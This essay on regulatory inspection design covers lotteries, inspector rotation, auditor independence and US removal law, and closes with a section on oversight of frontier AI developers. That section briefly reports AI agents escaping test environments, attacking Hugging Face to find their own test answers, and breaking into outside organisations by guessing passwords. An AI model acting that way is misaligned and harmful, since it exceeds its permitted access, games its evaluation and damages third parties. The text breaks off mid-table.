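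Using past records to choose inspections can work better than either judgement or random selection. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied a programme in which OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, listed workplaces with high injury rates and picked some at random when an office could not visit them all. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. The researchers then used statistical models trained on past records to predict where inspections would prevent the most injuries. OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by inspecting those workplaces instead.

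Johnson and colleagues could measure this only because OSHA had chosen some workplaces at random. If an agency inspects only firms it suspects and finds violations at 40% of them, it can't tell how common violations are among the firms it didn't inspect. If it also inspects 100 firms at random and finds violations at 15, it can estimate that about 15% of all firms are breaking the rules, and compare the two rates to see how much better its targeting does than chance. Without the random sample, an agency can spend years sending inspectors to firms with past violations and take its high success rate as proof that it is choosing well.

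Targeting inspections by reported injury rates also gives employers a reason to record fewer injuries. If they do, the agency will train its model on false records. Random visits can also expose this underreporting, because they reach firms that report few injuries.

### The cost of being predictable

Inspections find fewer violations when firms know they are coming. During the pandemic, health inspectors in Maricopa County, Arizona, switched to scheduled video inspections for kitchens that serve vulnerable people, such as those in hospitals and nursing homes. Most other kitchens still received surprise visits. In *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, Makofske (2024) tracked five kinds of violation that inspectors could test for in either format, so that the limits of a camera would not explain the difference. The scheduled inspections found about half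 as many of these violations as expected, and the number recovered when surprise visits resumed.

A minimum inspection frequency can make visits predictable even if no one announces the dates. KFF describes the usual gap between standard surveys as nine to fifteen months. A nursing home that passed its last survey three months ago can expect another six months without one, while a home in its fourteenth month knows that surveyors should arrive within weeks and can bring in extra staff. Complaints can prompt a visit at any time, but neither homes nor residents can count on that. The cheapest remedy is to pick the survey date at random within the permitted period. A small number of extra visits to homes chosen at random from the full list would make a survey possible even in the first months after the last one.

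Unannounced inspections also lead to some wasted trips. MSHA made 982 visits to idle mines, partly because it must not warn operators that inspectors are coming. An agency that inspects without notice has to plan for such trips, and its law should require inspectors to return to the sites they found idle.

### Choosing and combining

A minimum inspection frequency suits sites where one failure can kill many people and where conditions change quickly between visits, as in a mine whose roof shifts as digging advances. It is also the best protection when a legislature doubts that future leaders will want to inspect at all. But it works only if the law defines a completed inspection and lists the exemptions, and if someone outside the agency checks the number completed. It also needs funding that rises with the number of sites, which neither MSHA nor the nursing-home surveyors had.

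Inspection lotteries work well when there are many similar sites and the overseer knows little about them, especially if officials might want to protect some of them. Brazil's municipalities are a good example. The law should set each site's yearly chance of inspection, because a government that controls the number of draws can shrink the programme without rigging any of them.

Targeting inspections works best where a few firms cause most of the harm and the agency has reliable records or experienced staff to find them, as in Gujarat. Most agencies have some information but not enough, so few should rely on only one method.

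CMS has begun to combine a minimum inspection frequency with targeting. From 8 September 2026, according to the Virginia Department of Health, well-rated nursing homes across the country can qualify for a shorter survey by fewer staff. CMS (2026) says that about 12% of homes will qualify at first. They need the top overall rating, no recent findings of harm and no recent change of owner. They must still have a survey at least every 15 months. Inspectors are meant to spend the time saved on serious complaints and weaker homes.

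NursingHome411, an advocacy site, objects to shorter surveys for top-rated homes because a home can deteriorate quickly when managers leave or owners cut spending, long before its rating changes. It also argues that surveyors already miss a lot of harm, which makes the ratings too generous. The time saved may also be small. If a short survey takes half the usual time, using it for 12% of homes saves about 6% of the hours spent on standard surveys, less than half the time needed to survey the 13% of homes that are overdue. Full surveys of a random sample of top-rated homes would address the advocates' main worry by showing whether the ratings can be trusted.

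A law could combine quotas, random selection and agency discretion. Suppose an agency oversees 1,000 sites and can carry out 600 inspections a year. The law requires it to visit every site once every four years, on a random date, and to hold a yearly lottery that gives each site a 10% chance of an extra visit. The agency chooses the remaining inspections itself. Now suppose its budget falls by a fifth.

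| | Normal year | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 250 | 250 |
| Lottery | 100 | 100 |
| Targeted | 250 | 130 |
| Total | 600 | 480 |

The whole cut falls on targeted inspections, which drop by 48%. If each of them prevents three times as much harm as a random visit, as in Gujarat, this is the worst place to cut. The legislature can reduce the effect by letting a full targeted inspection count as the site's four-yearly visit. If 50 of the 130 targeted sites were due for one that year anyway, the agency could do 50 more inspections. A recent inspection should not exempt a firm from the lottery, because the firm would then know that it could not be drawn.

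## Terms of office, rotation and who pays the auditor

Quotas and lotteries determine how many inspections take place and, to some extent, where, but not who runs the agency, which inspector is sent or who pays the inspector. A problem with any of these can undermine an inspection even if it happens on schedule. Legislatures have written rules for all three, and in June 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down one of the oldest.

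### The Comptroller General's fifteen years

Under Title 31 of the U.S. Code, the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, serves a single fifteen-year term, so he has no reason to please whoever would decide on his reappointment. Congress can remove him early by impeachment. It can also remove him by joint resolution after a hearing, but only for permanent disability, inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance, or a felony or other conduct involving moral turpitude. A joint resolution needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto, so neither Congress nor the president can easily remove him without the other.

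The Comptroller General's fifteen-year term was a compromise. The House wanted him to serve until he was 70, the Senate wanted a single seven-year term, and a conference committee settled on fifteen years (Trask, 1991, *GAO History 1921-1991*). Until then, the government's auditors had worked inside the Treasury, where, according to the congressman who sponsored the House bill, they "dare not criticize an executive official". President Wilson vetoed the first version in 1920 because it let Congress remove the Comptroller General without the president's agreement. President Harding signed the 1921 version, which required the president's signature for removal.

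The first Comptroller General, John McCarl, came to the job from the Republicans' congressional campaign committee, but Trask credits him with establishing the independence of the office. He served his full fifteen-year term and spent its last few years quarrelling over New Deal spending with President Roosevelt, who could not dismiss him. According to Havens, Congress rejected Roosevelt's plan to cut back GAO's powers, and by 1989 nobody had tried to remove a Comptroller General.

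But Roosevelt could choose a successor, and in 1940 he picked a congressman whom he expected to be more sympathetic. In 1980 Congress tried to narrow the president's choice. When the post is vacant, a commission of ten congressional leaders from both parties must now recommend at least three people. Havens explains that the Constitution does not allow Congress to bind the president to the list, so in principle he can nominate someone else.

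That weakness became important in 2026. The last Comptroller General, Gene Dodaro, finished his term in December 2025, and in November 2026 the White House nominated Eric Ueland. He is a deputy to Russell Vought at the White House budget office, whose spending freezes GAO has repeatedly found unlawful, according to WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'*. In early December a Senate committee approved Ueland by 8 votes to 7, along party lines, according to FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*. The committee's senior Democrat said the commission never met. Dodaro and his predecessor, David Walker, argue that the law requires the commission to send the president a list of candidates. James Lankford, a Republican senator who supports Ueland, thinks the White House followed the letter of the law but is not sure it followed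 the spirit.

McCarl's career is a reason not to judge a nominee only by his past employers. Still, if the full Senate confirms Ueland and his critics are right, the rules that protected McCarl from Roosevelt would keep Ueland in office into the early 2040s. A long term makes each appointment matter more, so it needs a selection process that the appointing side can't skip.

Security of tenure has also done little to protect GAO's proactive work. The office shifted to requested work even though every Comptroller General during the shift had a fifteen-year term, because committees can fill an auditor's schedule without removing him. Leaver found that longer terms go with more reviews among electricity regulators, but they had more freedom to choose their own cases.

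### Trump v. Slaughter

GAO reports to Congress and cannot fine or sue the firms it audits. Most US regulators can, and many are led by several commissioners with fixed, staggered terms. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has five commissioners who serve seven-year terms. Its founding act let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), and Congress relied on the ruling when it set up other agencies.

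In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The dismissal letters cited none of the three faults and gave only one reason, that their service did not fit the administration's priorities, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

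According to Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive power" to one person, the president, so anyone who uses part of that power must answer to him and he must be able to remove them at will. In its view, the FTC uses that power because it makes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues in federal court. Justice Sotomayor replied for the dissenters that the Constitution has no provision on removal, and that Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887.

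In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, upholding its governors' protection from removal because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition". The dissenters asked why only the agency that sets monetary policy should escape the rule, and what would become of ordinary civil servants. The Court left open whether the president can directly dismiss officials whom an agency's head appoints. Dozens of other commissions have removal clauses like the FTC's, and the Congressional Research Service describes these clauses as legally precarious.

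| Office | Term | Who can remove the holder, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Comptroller General | 15 years, once | Congress, for listed causes or by impeachment |
| Federal Reserve governor | 14 years | The president, for cause |
| FTC commissioner | 7 years | The president, for any reason |
| CFPB director | 5 years | The president, for any reason (since a 2020 ruling) |

The seven-year term is now only a maximum. If a commissioner faces a 20% chance of dismissal at the end of each year, she can expect to serve about four years (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁶ ≈ 3.95). By Leaver's reasoning, such a short stay should make her less willing to start reviews. Dismissal is also more likely when the presidency changes party, so enforcement at these agencies should follow presidential elections more closely than it used to, though it is far too early for data to test this prediction.

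Congress still has other tools. The Congressional Research Service lists withholding the Senate's consent to nominees, requiring a quorum (a minimum number of members present) before a commission can act, and requiring more than a simple majority for decisions, so that at least one member of the minority party must agree. These tools can block an agency's actions but can't make it inspect anyone, and they can even make inaction worse. When Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board had two members left, one short of the three it needs to decide cases.

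A legislature that wants steady enforcement may have to rely on something other than job protection for the agency's head. The Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for how agencies work, and a required minimum level of inspections binds whoever is in charge.

### Rotating inspectors

A firm may deal with the same inspector for longer than with any agency head. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) estimates how the risk of a recall at a medical device plant changed with the number of times the latest US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) investigator had been there. The data cover seven years, 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants.

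The risk of a recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. A clean report from a first visit was a good sign that the plant would avoid recalls, but reports became less predictive the more often the investigator had been there.

The FDA did not assign investigators at random, so it might have been sending familiar ones back to troubled plants. In the appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball and colleagues found that neither recent recalls nor the result of the previous inspection predicted how familiar the next investigator would be with the plant. Plants whose devices needed the strictest form of approval did see more repeat visits, but the main estimates account for that. Investigators who knew a plant well were also no less likely to record the most serious kind of finding. This fits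 Siemsen's explanation, that the plants relaxed, better than it fits investigators becoming more lenient.

About a third of the inspections were repeat visits, and 73% of those were by the investigator who had made the previous visit. These back-to-back visits accounted for nearly all the added risk, each raising the risk of a recall by about 22%. Each return after a colleague's visit lowered it by about 40%. That second figure is based on 423 visits and looks too large to come only from a change of investigator. But it suggests that an agency need not ban investigators from returning, as long as a colleague makes a visit in between.

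*Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (INFORMS, 2017) estimates that never sending an investigator to the same plant twice would reduce device recalls by about 100 a year, or 20%, for $800,000 in extra travel. That is about $8,000 per recall avoided, which is very cheap if the estimate is even roughly right.

Inspectors seem to find fewer violations in restaurants they have visited before. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied 426,831 inspections of Florida restaurants between 2003 and 2010. Inspectors found about 9.4 violations on their first visit to a restaurant, almost two more than returning inspectors found. The number dropped sharply when the same inspector came back and jumped again when a new one took over.

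Jin and Lee rule out capture because only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine, the average fine was $861, and a separate branch set the amount, so a bribe would have bought very little. A restaurant that did want to bribe an inspector would also have had every reason to do it on the first visit. Jin and Lee argue instead that restaurants learn what a particular inspector cares about and fix those things first, while inspectors check everything on the first visit but later look mainly where they found problems before. After allowing for differences between inspectors, they still found that a new inspector reported 13–18% more violations than her predecessor had on a second visit. They attribute roughly half to two-thirds of the original gap to fading attention.

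In a simulation that assigned inspectors at random within each district, more than 80% of visits were the inspector's first to that site, up from 27%, and inspectors detected 11–18% more violations, depending on the type. Making every inspector as strict as the strictest one would increase detection by 12 to 17 times as much, which favours training over rotation unless training costs more than 12 to 17 times as much. But the inspector who writes up the most violations is not necessarily the most accurate, so I would trust the simulation of rotation more.

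Rotation adds inspection time as well as travel, because a new inspector has to learn the site. Suppose an agency has 10,000 inspector hours, and a returning inspector takes 10 hours per visit and finds 8 violations. A new inspector finds 15% more, or 9.2, but takes 12 hours. The agency can then make 1,000 visits with returning inspectors and find 8,000 violations, or make 833 visits with new ones and find about 7,670. In this example, rotation increases the total only if it lengthens visits by less than 15%. The added time is probably below that for a restaurant kitchen, but may not be for a chemical works.

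Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 factories that supply global brands in *What shapes the gatekeepers?* Audit teams found fewer violations when they had been to the factory before, and also when they had less experience or training. The best choice is therefore an experienced auditor who is new to the site. Moving inspectors between sites keeps their general skill within the agency, and good files can preserve some of what they knew about each site.

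### Rotating audit partners

The law requires rotation mainly in the auditing of company accounts. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which limits both the partner who leads a public company's audit and the partner who reviews it to five years in a row. SEC rules then keep both away from that client for another five years.

The accounting firm can stay indefinitely. Its files and junior staff remain in place, so a new partner doesn't have to start from nothing. Congress considered requiring firms to rotate as well, and asked GAO to study the idea. In GAO's 2003 report, most of the largest accounting firms estimated that the first year of an audit would cost over 20% more than later years, because the new auditors would have to learn the client's business. Those firms had an interest in a high estimate, but it is hard to dispute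 that the first year costs more. GAO did not recommend compulsory rotation of firms, but the European Union adopted it in 2014, generally with a limit of ten years.

If an audit firm spends 1,000 hours on an ordinary audit and 200 more in its first year with a client, to make up for the knowledge lost when the previous firm left, then changing firms every year adds 20% to the average yearly hours. Changing every five years adds 4%, and every ten years adds 2%. The FDA's results suggest that some of the harm from familiarity appears by the second visit. Together, these are a reason to alternate inspectors often where visits are short, and to change audit firms rarely.

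Rotating the partner does nothing about money. The new partner inherits the same client, who can still take the fee elsewhere.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

In Gujarat, private auditors checked the pollution from industrial plants each year, and the plants chose and paid them. An auditor who reported high readings risked losing the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, that covered 473 plants. About half of them, picked at random, were audited under new rules.

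For those plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant could not pick a lenient auditor or withhold payment from a strict one. Independent technicians then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' pollution readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat readings earned more.

Under the old rules, auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, while the back-checks found that 59% did. A regulator reading the reports would have learned of about one offender in eight.

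Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. In response, the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If emissions follow a bell curve, that would move a typical plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, presumably because they had the most to fear once the regulator had accurate figures.

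The experiment made all the changes at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Random assignment and the central pool remove the auditor's reason to please the plant, but not her reason to stay at home and invent the numbers. Back-checks discourage this. If she invents ten readings and each has a 20% chance of being back-checked, the chance that none is checked is only 11% (0.8¹⁰). Back-checks would also have caught some false readings under the old payment system, but nobody tested them alone.

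Evidence from supplier audits is similar, though it doesn't come from an experiment. Short and colleagues found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did.

A law can avoid both direct payment by the firm and a bill for taxpayers by charging each firm a compulsory fee, pooling the money and letting the overseer pay the auditors. Random assignment is harder to copy where there are few qualified auditors. Four large accounting firms audit most big American companies, and if two of them also sell a company other services, the lottery can only choose between the other two.

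### Inspecting the auditors

Back-checks have to continue after an experiment ends. For company accounts in the United States, they are the job of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Each year the board must inspect every accounting firm that audits more than 100 public companies, and it must inspect smaller firms at least every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the staff who did the work.

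This is a minimum inspection requirement like the one for mines, but it applies to auditors rather than the companies they audit. The board's funding is protected too, because companies and brokers must pay a fee to support it. Part of each inspection report is public, but the board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential if the firm fixes the problems within twelve months. This gives the firm a reason to act quickly, but it also hides the worst findings from investors when they are most useful.

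The board's weak point is its dependence on the SEC, which appoints its members and approves its budget. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the members had too much protection from dismissal, and the SEC has since been able to remove them at will. The SEC's own statute doesn't explicitly protect commissioners from removal, and after *Slaughter* a president can change the board's priorities by replacing commissioners, who can then replace board members.

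Congress can also abolish the PCAOB. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have closed the board and given its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision before the bill became law that July, and the inspection schedule stayed in place. The board's chair, Erica Williams, left the same month, soon after Paul Atkins took over the SEC.

### Accountability for inaction

A firm that thinks an agency has treated it unfairly can usually go to court, but people who think the agency should have acted against the firm usually cannot. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the FDA to stop states from using drugs it had never approved for that purpose. The agency refused and the prisoners sued, but the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they have no power to review a decision not to enforce.

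The Court reasoned that an agency deciding whether to act has to weigh its budget, its chances of winning and its other priorities, which it knows better than a judge does. It also said that an agency that does nothing is not using force against anyone, and that prosecutors have long had the same freedom. These are good reasons in a single case, since a court that could order any investigation would end up running the agency. But over thousands of cases the rule reinforces the imbalance in Leaver's model, because only the mistake of doing too much can end in a public defeat.

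The presumption doesn't hold if the statute sets out how the agency must use its enforcement powers. The Court also left open whether judges could step in when an agency adopts a general policy so extreme that it amounts to abandoning its duties. *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) later clarified that judges can order an agency to take a specific step that the law requires, but can't supervise how well it pursues a general goal. Inspecting each underground mine four times a year is a specific step, while protecting miners is a general goal.

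Even a clear legal duty can be enforced in court only if someone has the right to sue over it. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), two states sued, claiming that immigration officials were not arresting people whom the law said they "shall" arrest. The Supreme Court held that the states lacked standing, meaning they had no injury that a court could remedy. Congress can sometimes solve this by specifying who may sue. The Clean Air Act lets members of the public sue the EPA when it fails to perform a mandatory duty, and environmental groups regularly do so when the agency misses deadlines.

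Work that a court orders in these lawsuits acts like mandated work in the capacity model, so a legislature that puts every useful task under an enforceable deadline may leave the regulator no time for proactive inspections.

Published targets limit the agency's discretion less, but their effect depends on who monitors them. HSE rushed to finish its inspections in the last quarter of 2025–26 to meet a target that no court could have enforced. HSE had set the target itself, well below the number of inspections it had completed three years earlier. A target works better if the legislature or an outside auditor sets it, and if the agency also reports the serious tips and referrals it decided not to pursue. Those reports would expose some mistakes that otherwise stay hidden.

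A legislature can also require an agency to explain its inspection numbers while leaving the inspections themselves to its judgement. Suppose a law requires an agency to publish its planned number of proactive inspections each January and, by the following March, the number it carried out and the reasons for any gap. An agency that planned 600 and carried out 450 could defend its choice. If it published nothing, a plaintiff with standing could ask a court to order the report, because publishing by a set date is a specific step, but no judge would order the missing 150 inspections.

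## Current oversight rules for frontier AI developers

A court can order an agency to carry out inspections only if a law requires them. None of the regimes below requires officials to inspect a frontier AI developer at set intervals. Most checks begin when a company reports its own incident or when officials decide to start one.

| Regime | What starts a check | Who does it | If nobody starts one |
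|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office's own decision, sometimes after an incident, complaint or expert alert | AI Office staff, or experts the Commission appoints | The model goes unevaluated |
| White House accord | The company's promise | An auditor the company hires | No penalty |
| California's SB 53 | A report from the company, a member of the public or an employee | The state attorney general can sue, but no one has to audit | The company publishes its own assessments |
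| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A report from the company | A new state office, with lawsuits by the attorney general | Much the same as in California |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | A yearly deadline for the audit, and mostly complaints for enforcement | An auditor the employer hires, then the city | Employers can skip the audit unnoticed |
| British and US AI institutes | An agreement with the developer | The institute | No evaluation |

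### What the AI Office can do

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Companies that offer these models in the EU must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models, which the act describes as carrying "systemic risk", must also test the models, protect them against theft, reduce large-scale dangers and report serious incidents. The European Commission could not punish breaches until 2 August 2026.

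The European Commission enforces the EU AI Act's rules for frontier AI developers through its AI Office. Under the act's *Article 91* (European Commission), the Commission can demand documents and any other information it needs to judge whether a company complies. Under *Article 92* (European Commission), the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, with access that may extend to source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A company that ignores a demand for information or refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

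These two articles don't mention a power to interview people or inspect a company's premises when investigating models. The office can do both when investigating some AI products, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model, according to Mondaq.

The act almost always says that the office "may" use these powers. It may evaluate a model if the company's documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate systemic risks. Article 92 requires the Commission to adopt detailed rules for evaluations, but doesn't require it to evaluate any models. The AI Office would therefore miss no deadline if it never evaluated a model, whereas the US mine inspectorate did miss deadlines when it skipped 147 inspections in 2006.

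Outside experts can press the office to act. The Commission has recruited a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for the stricter duties. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, or at least 31 of the 60, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the Commission "may" then use its powers to assess the matter, but it does not have to.

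The panel is a better warning mechanism than most because its members understand the technology and can gather information on their own initiative. But to get documents a developer won't volunteer, they must ask the Commission to demand them, and the Commission can decline.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical compliance dialogues the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases in which dialogue isn't sufficient. The dialogues are proactive, since the office chooses to hold them, and they can cover a developer's internal testing and safeguards. But there is no public count of them. If the office replaced half of them with formal demands, its published enforcement would rise even though it was checking no more companies.

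### Who may complain about a model

The public can't use the AI Office's complaint form to complain about general-purpose models, as press reports say. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of companies that provide these models.

The act itself is slightly less clear. Article 85 lets anyone complain about any suspected breach of the act to the relevant "market surveillance authority", the type of body that checks AI systems on sale. But *Article 89*, on monitoring model providers, gives only "downstream providers" a right to complain, meaning companies that build an AI system with a model inside it (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Under Article 89, a firm that sells hospital software built on an American model can complain that the developer never supplied the required documentation, but a patient whose case the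 software handles cannot.

The patient may still be able to complain about the software, and a chatbot user can use the public form if the same company made both the chatbot and the model. She can complain on the form that, for example, the chatbot failed to tell her it was a machine, but not that its developer skipped a safety test before release. She can still write to the office. A Commission official said it would monitor concerns raised by EU citizens (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*), but she has no right to an answer.

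Downstream providers are unlikely to report many safety problems. They can see whether documentation is missing, but not what happens in the developer's laboratory. They also depend on the developer for the model they sell, and their complaints to the European Commission are not anonymous, according to its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

People who work for or with a developer have a better way to report violations. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a whistleblower tool that lets engineers, contractors and compliance staff report in any EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. The tool could reveal harms that complaints usually miss, because it is meant for the people who can see them. It is too new for anyone to know how many will use it.

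These limits mean the AI Office won't receive as many complaints about general-purpose models as Europe's data protection authorities receive about privacy. Those authorities must handle every complaint from the public, and many say this leaves less time for their own investigations. The public form could still bring the office large numbers of complaints about chatbots. The limits also mean that, unless the office looks for breaches of the model rules, it will mostly hear about them from the companies that committed them.

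### The first requests for information

The office used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already been sent requests. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU, so he was in a good position to know.

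The later date may come from the announcement. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, posted about the requests on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29–30 August. The Commission confirmed the requests to the press on 1 September without naming the recipients.

Some requests asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The others went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. Mondaq reports more than 30 companies in this second group, whereas Borak and Boursorama give that figure for all recipients.

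The letters about training data are an example of proactive work. The office compared the list of companies with the list of published summaries and wrote to the companies that hadn't published one, without waiting for an author to complain. This check takes little effort because the law requires companies to publish the summaries, and anyone can see when one is missing. The office can't check compliance with the safety duties the same way, because a published safety document doesn't show whether the tests it describes were any good.

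The safety letters are harder to classify. They followed a summer of alarming incidents, but the office had been preparing for enforcement for a year and might have sent them anyway.

Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may lawfully leave a "simple" request unanswered for some AI systems. The rules for models don't allow this, since under Article 91 the company "shall supply" what the Commission asks for.

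### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

In mid-July 2026 an AI agent built on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agent was looking for the answers to its own test. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. A setup error had left the test environments connected to the internet.

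The AI Office didn't discover either case. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to officials in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. That is how incident reporting is supposed to work, and a developer that hid such a breach would take a large risk, because the victim could notice it. But a developer may not notice a breach, or may decide that a smaller one isn't serious enough to report.

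The office then studied documents that the companies had volunteered and judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 9 October Virkkunen convened the scientific panel. The office followed the panel's advice and sent the two companies requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Virkkunen confirmed the requests at a summit in Dublin, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered them on 14 October as an investigation.

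In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By then, almost five months had passed since the Hugging Face attack.

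The outcome of the proceedings may depend on whether the act applies to a model still in testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so some lawyers conclude that the act doesn't cover what a model does in a laboratory. A Commission official told reporters that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources also argue that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

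Under the official's reading, the rules start to apply only once a model has escaped, so the office can investigate an escape but can't use its formal powers beforehand to check whether the test environment was secure. It would have to rely on dialogue with the developer, which the developer can cut short. If the Commission's other argument succeeds, and careless testing is itself a breach, the office could use those powers before anything goes wrong. A court may have to decide whether that argument is right.

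Other developers have had similar accidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Google Gemini model accessed the systems of three real companies during a test, after guessing passwords and treating their use as permitted. Meta has also disclosed an incident. The press has named only OpenAI and Anthropic as the targets of the October requests.

### Thirty-six people

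The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the EU AI Act enforcement powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 on the AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. Agence Europe's earlier *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives similar, rounder figures. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts for the office, but they depend on the 2027 EU budget.

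With a staff of 36, a few incidents could displace the unit's own evaluations, even without complaints from the public. To illustrate with invented hours, suppose each person works 1,600 hours a year, or 57,600 in total, and an inquiry like the one into OpenAI takes eight of them half a year, or 6,400 hours. Two inquiries would use 22% of the unit's time, and adding one each for Google and Meta would raise that to 44%.

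On the same figures, the office's proactive share will depend heavily on whether it is measured by cases or by staff time. If the office sends 30 letters about missing training summaries, at 20 hours each, and opens two inquiries after incidents, 94% of its cases are proactive, but proactive work takes only about 4% of staff time.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models rather than wait for a major incident. She suggested cyberattacks as a possible starting point, but warned against ignoring biological risks just because there had been no visible accident. She also expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. The model of restarting costs discussed earlier supports her view, since an office that builds its evaluation team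 and equipment now will spend less to keep evaluating later.

Trade politics, however, creates pressure for weaker enforcement. Most of the leading developers are American, and President Trump has accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. He threatened a "very big price" after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. If that pressure works, it will probably affect evaluations that nobody has requested before it affects an inquiry that newspapers are following.

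### The White House accord

The United States has no federal law that requires audits of frontier models. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

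1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and ensures that the company acts on them.

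Banks and listed companies have used this structure for decades. A company that follows it seriously will catch some problems. The board committee is a useful addition because a safety team that objects to a profitable release needs someone above the product managers to hear the objection.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. National Law Review points out that it sets no penalties, names no federal agency to supervise it, and doesn't say who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor must test, or whether anyone may read the audit's results. The text says it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time.

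The original document also had no dates. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, reports that the administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed on some dates in early December, with SpaceX in place of xAI.

| What each company promised | By when |
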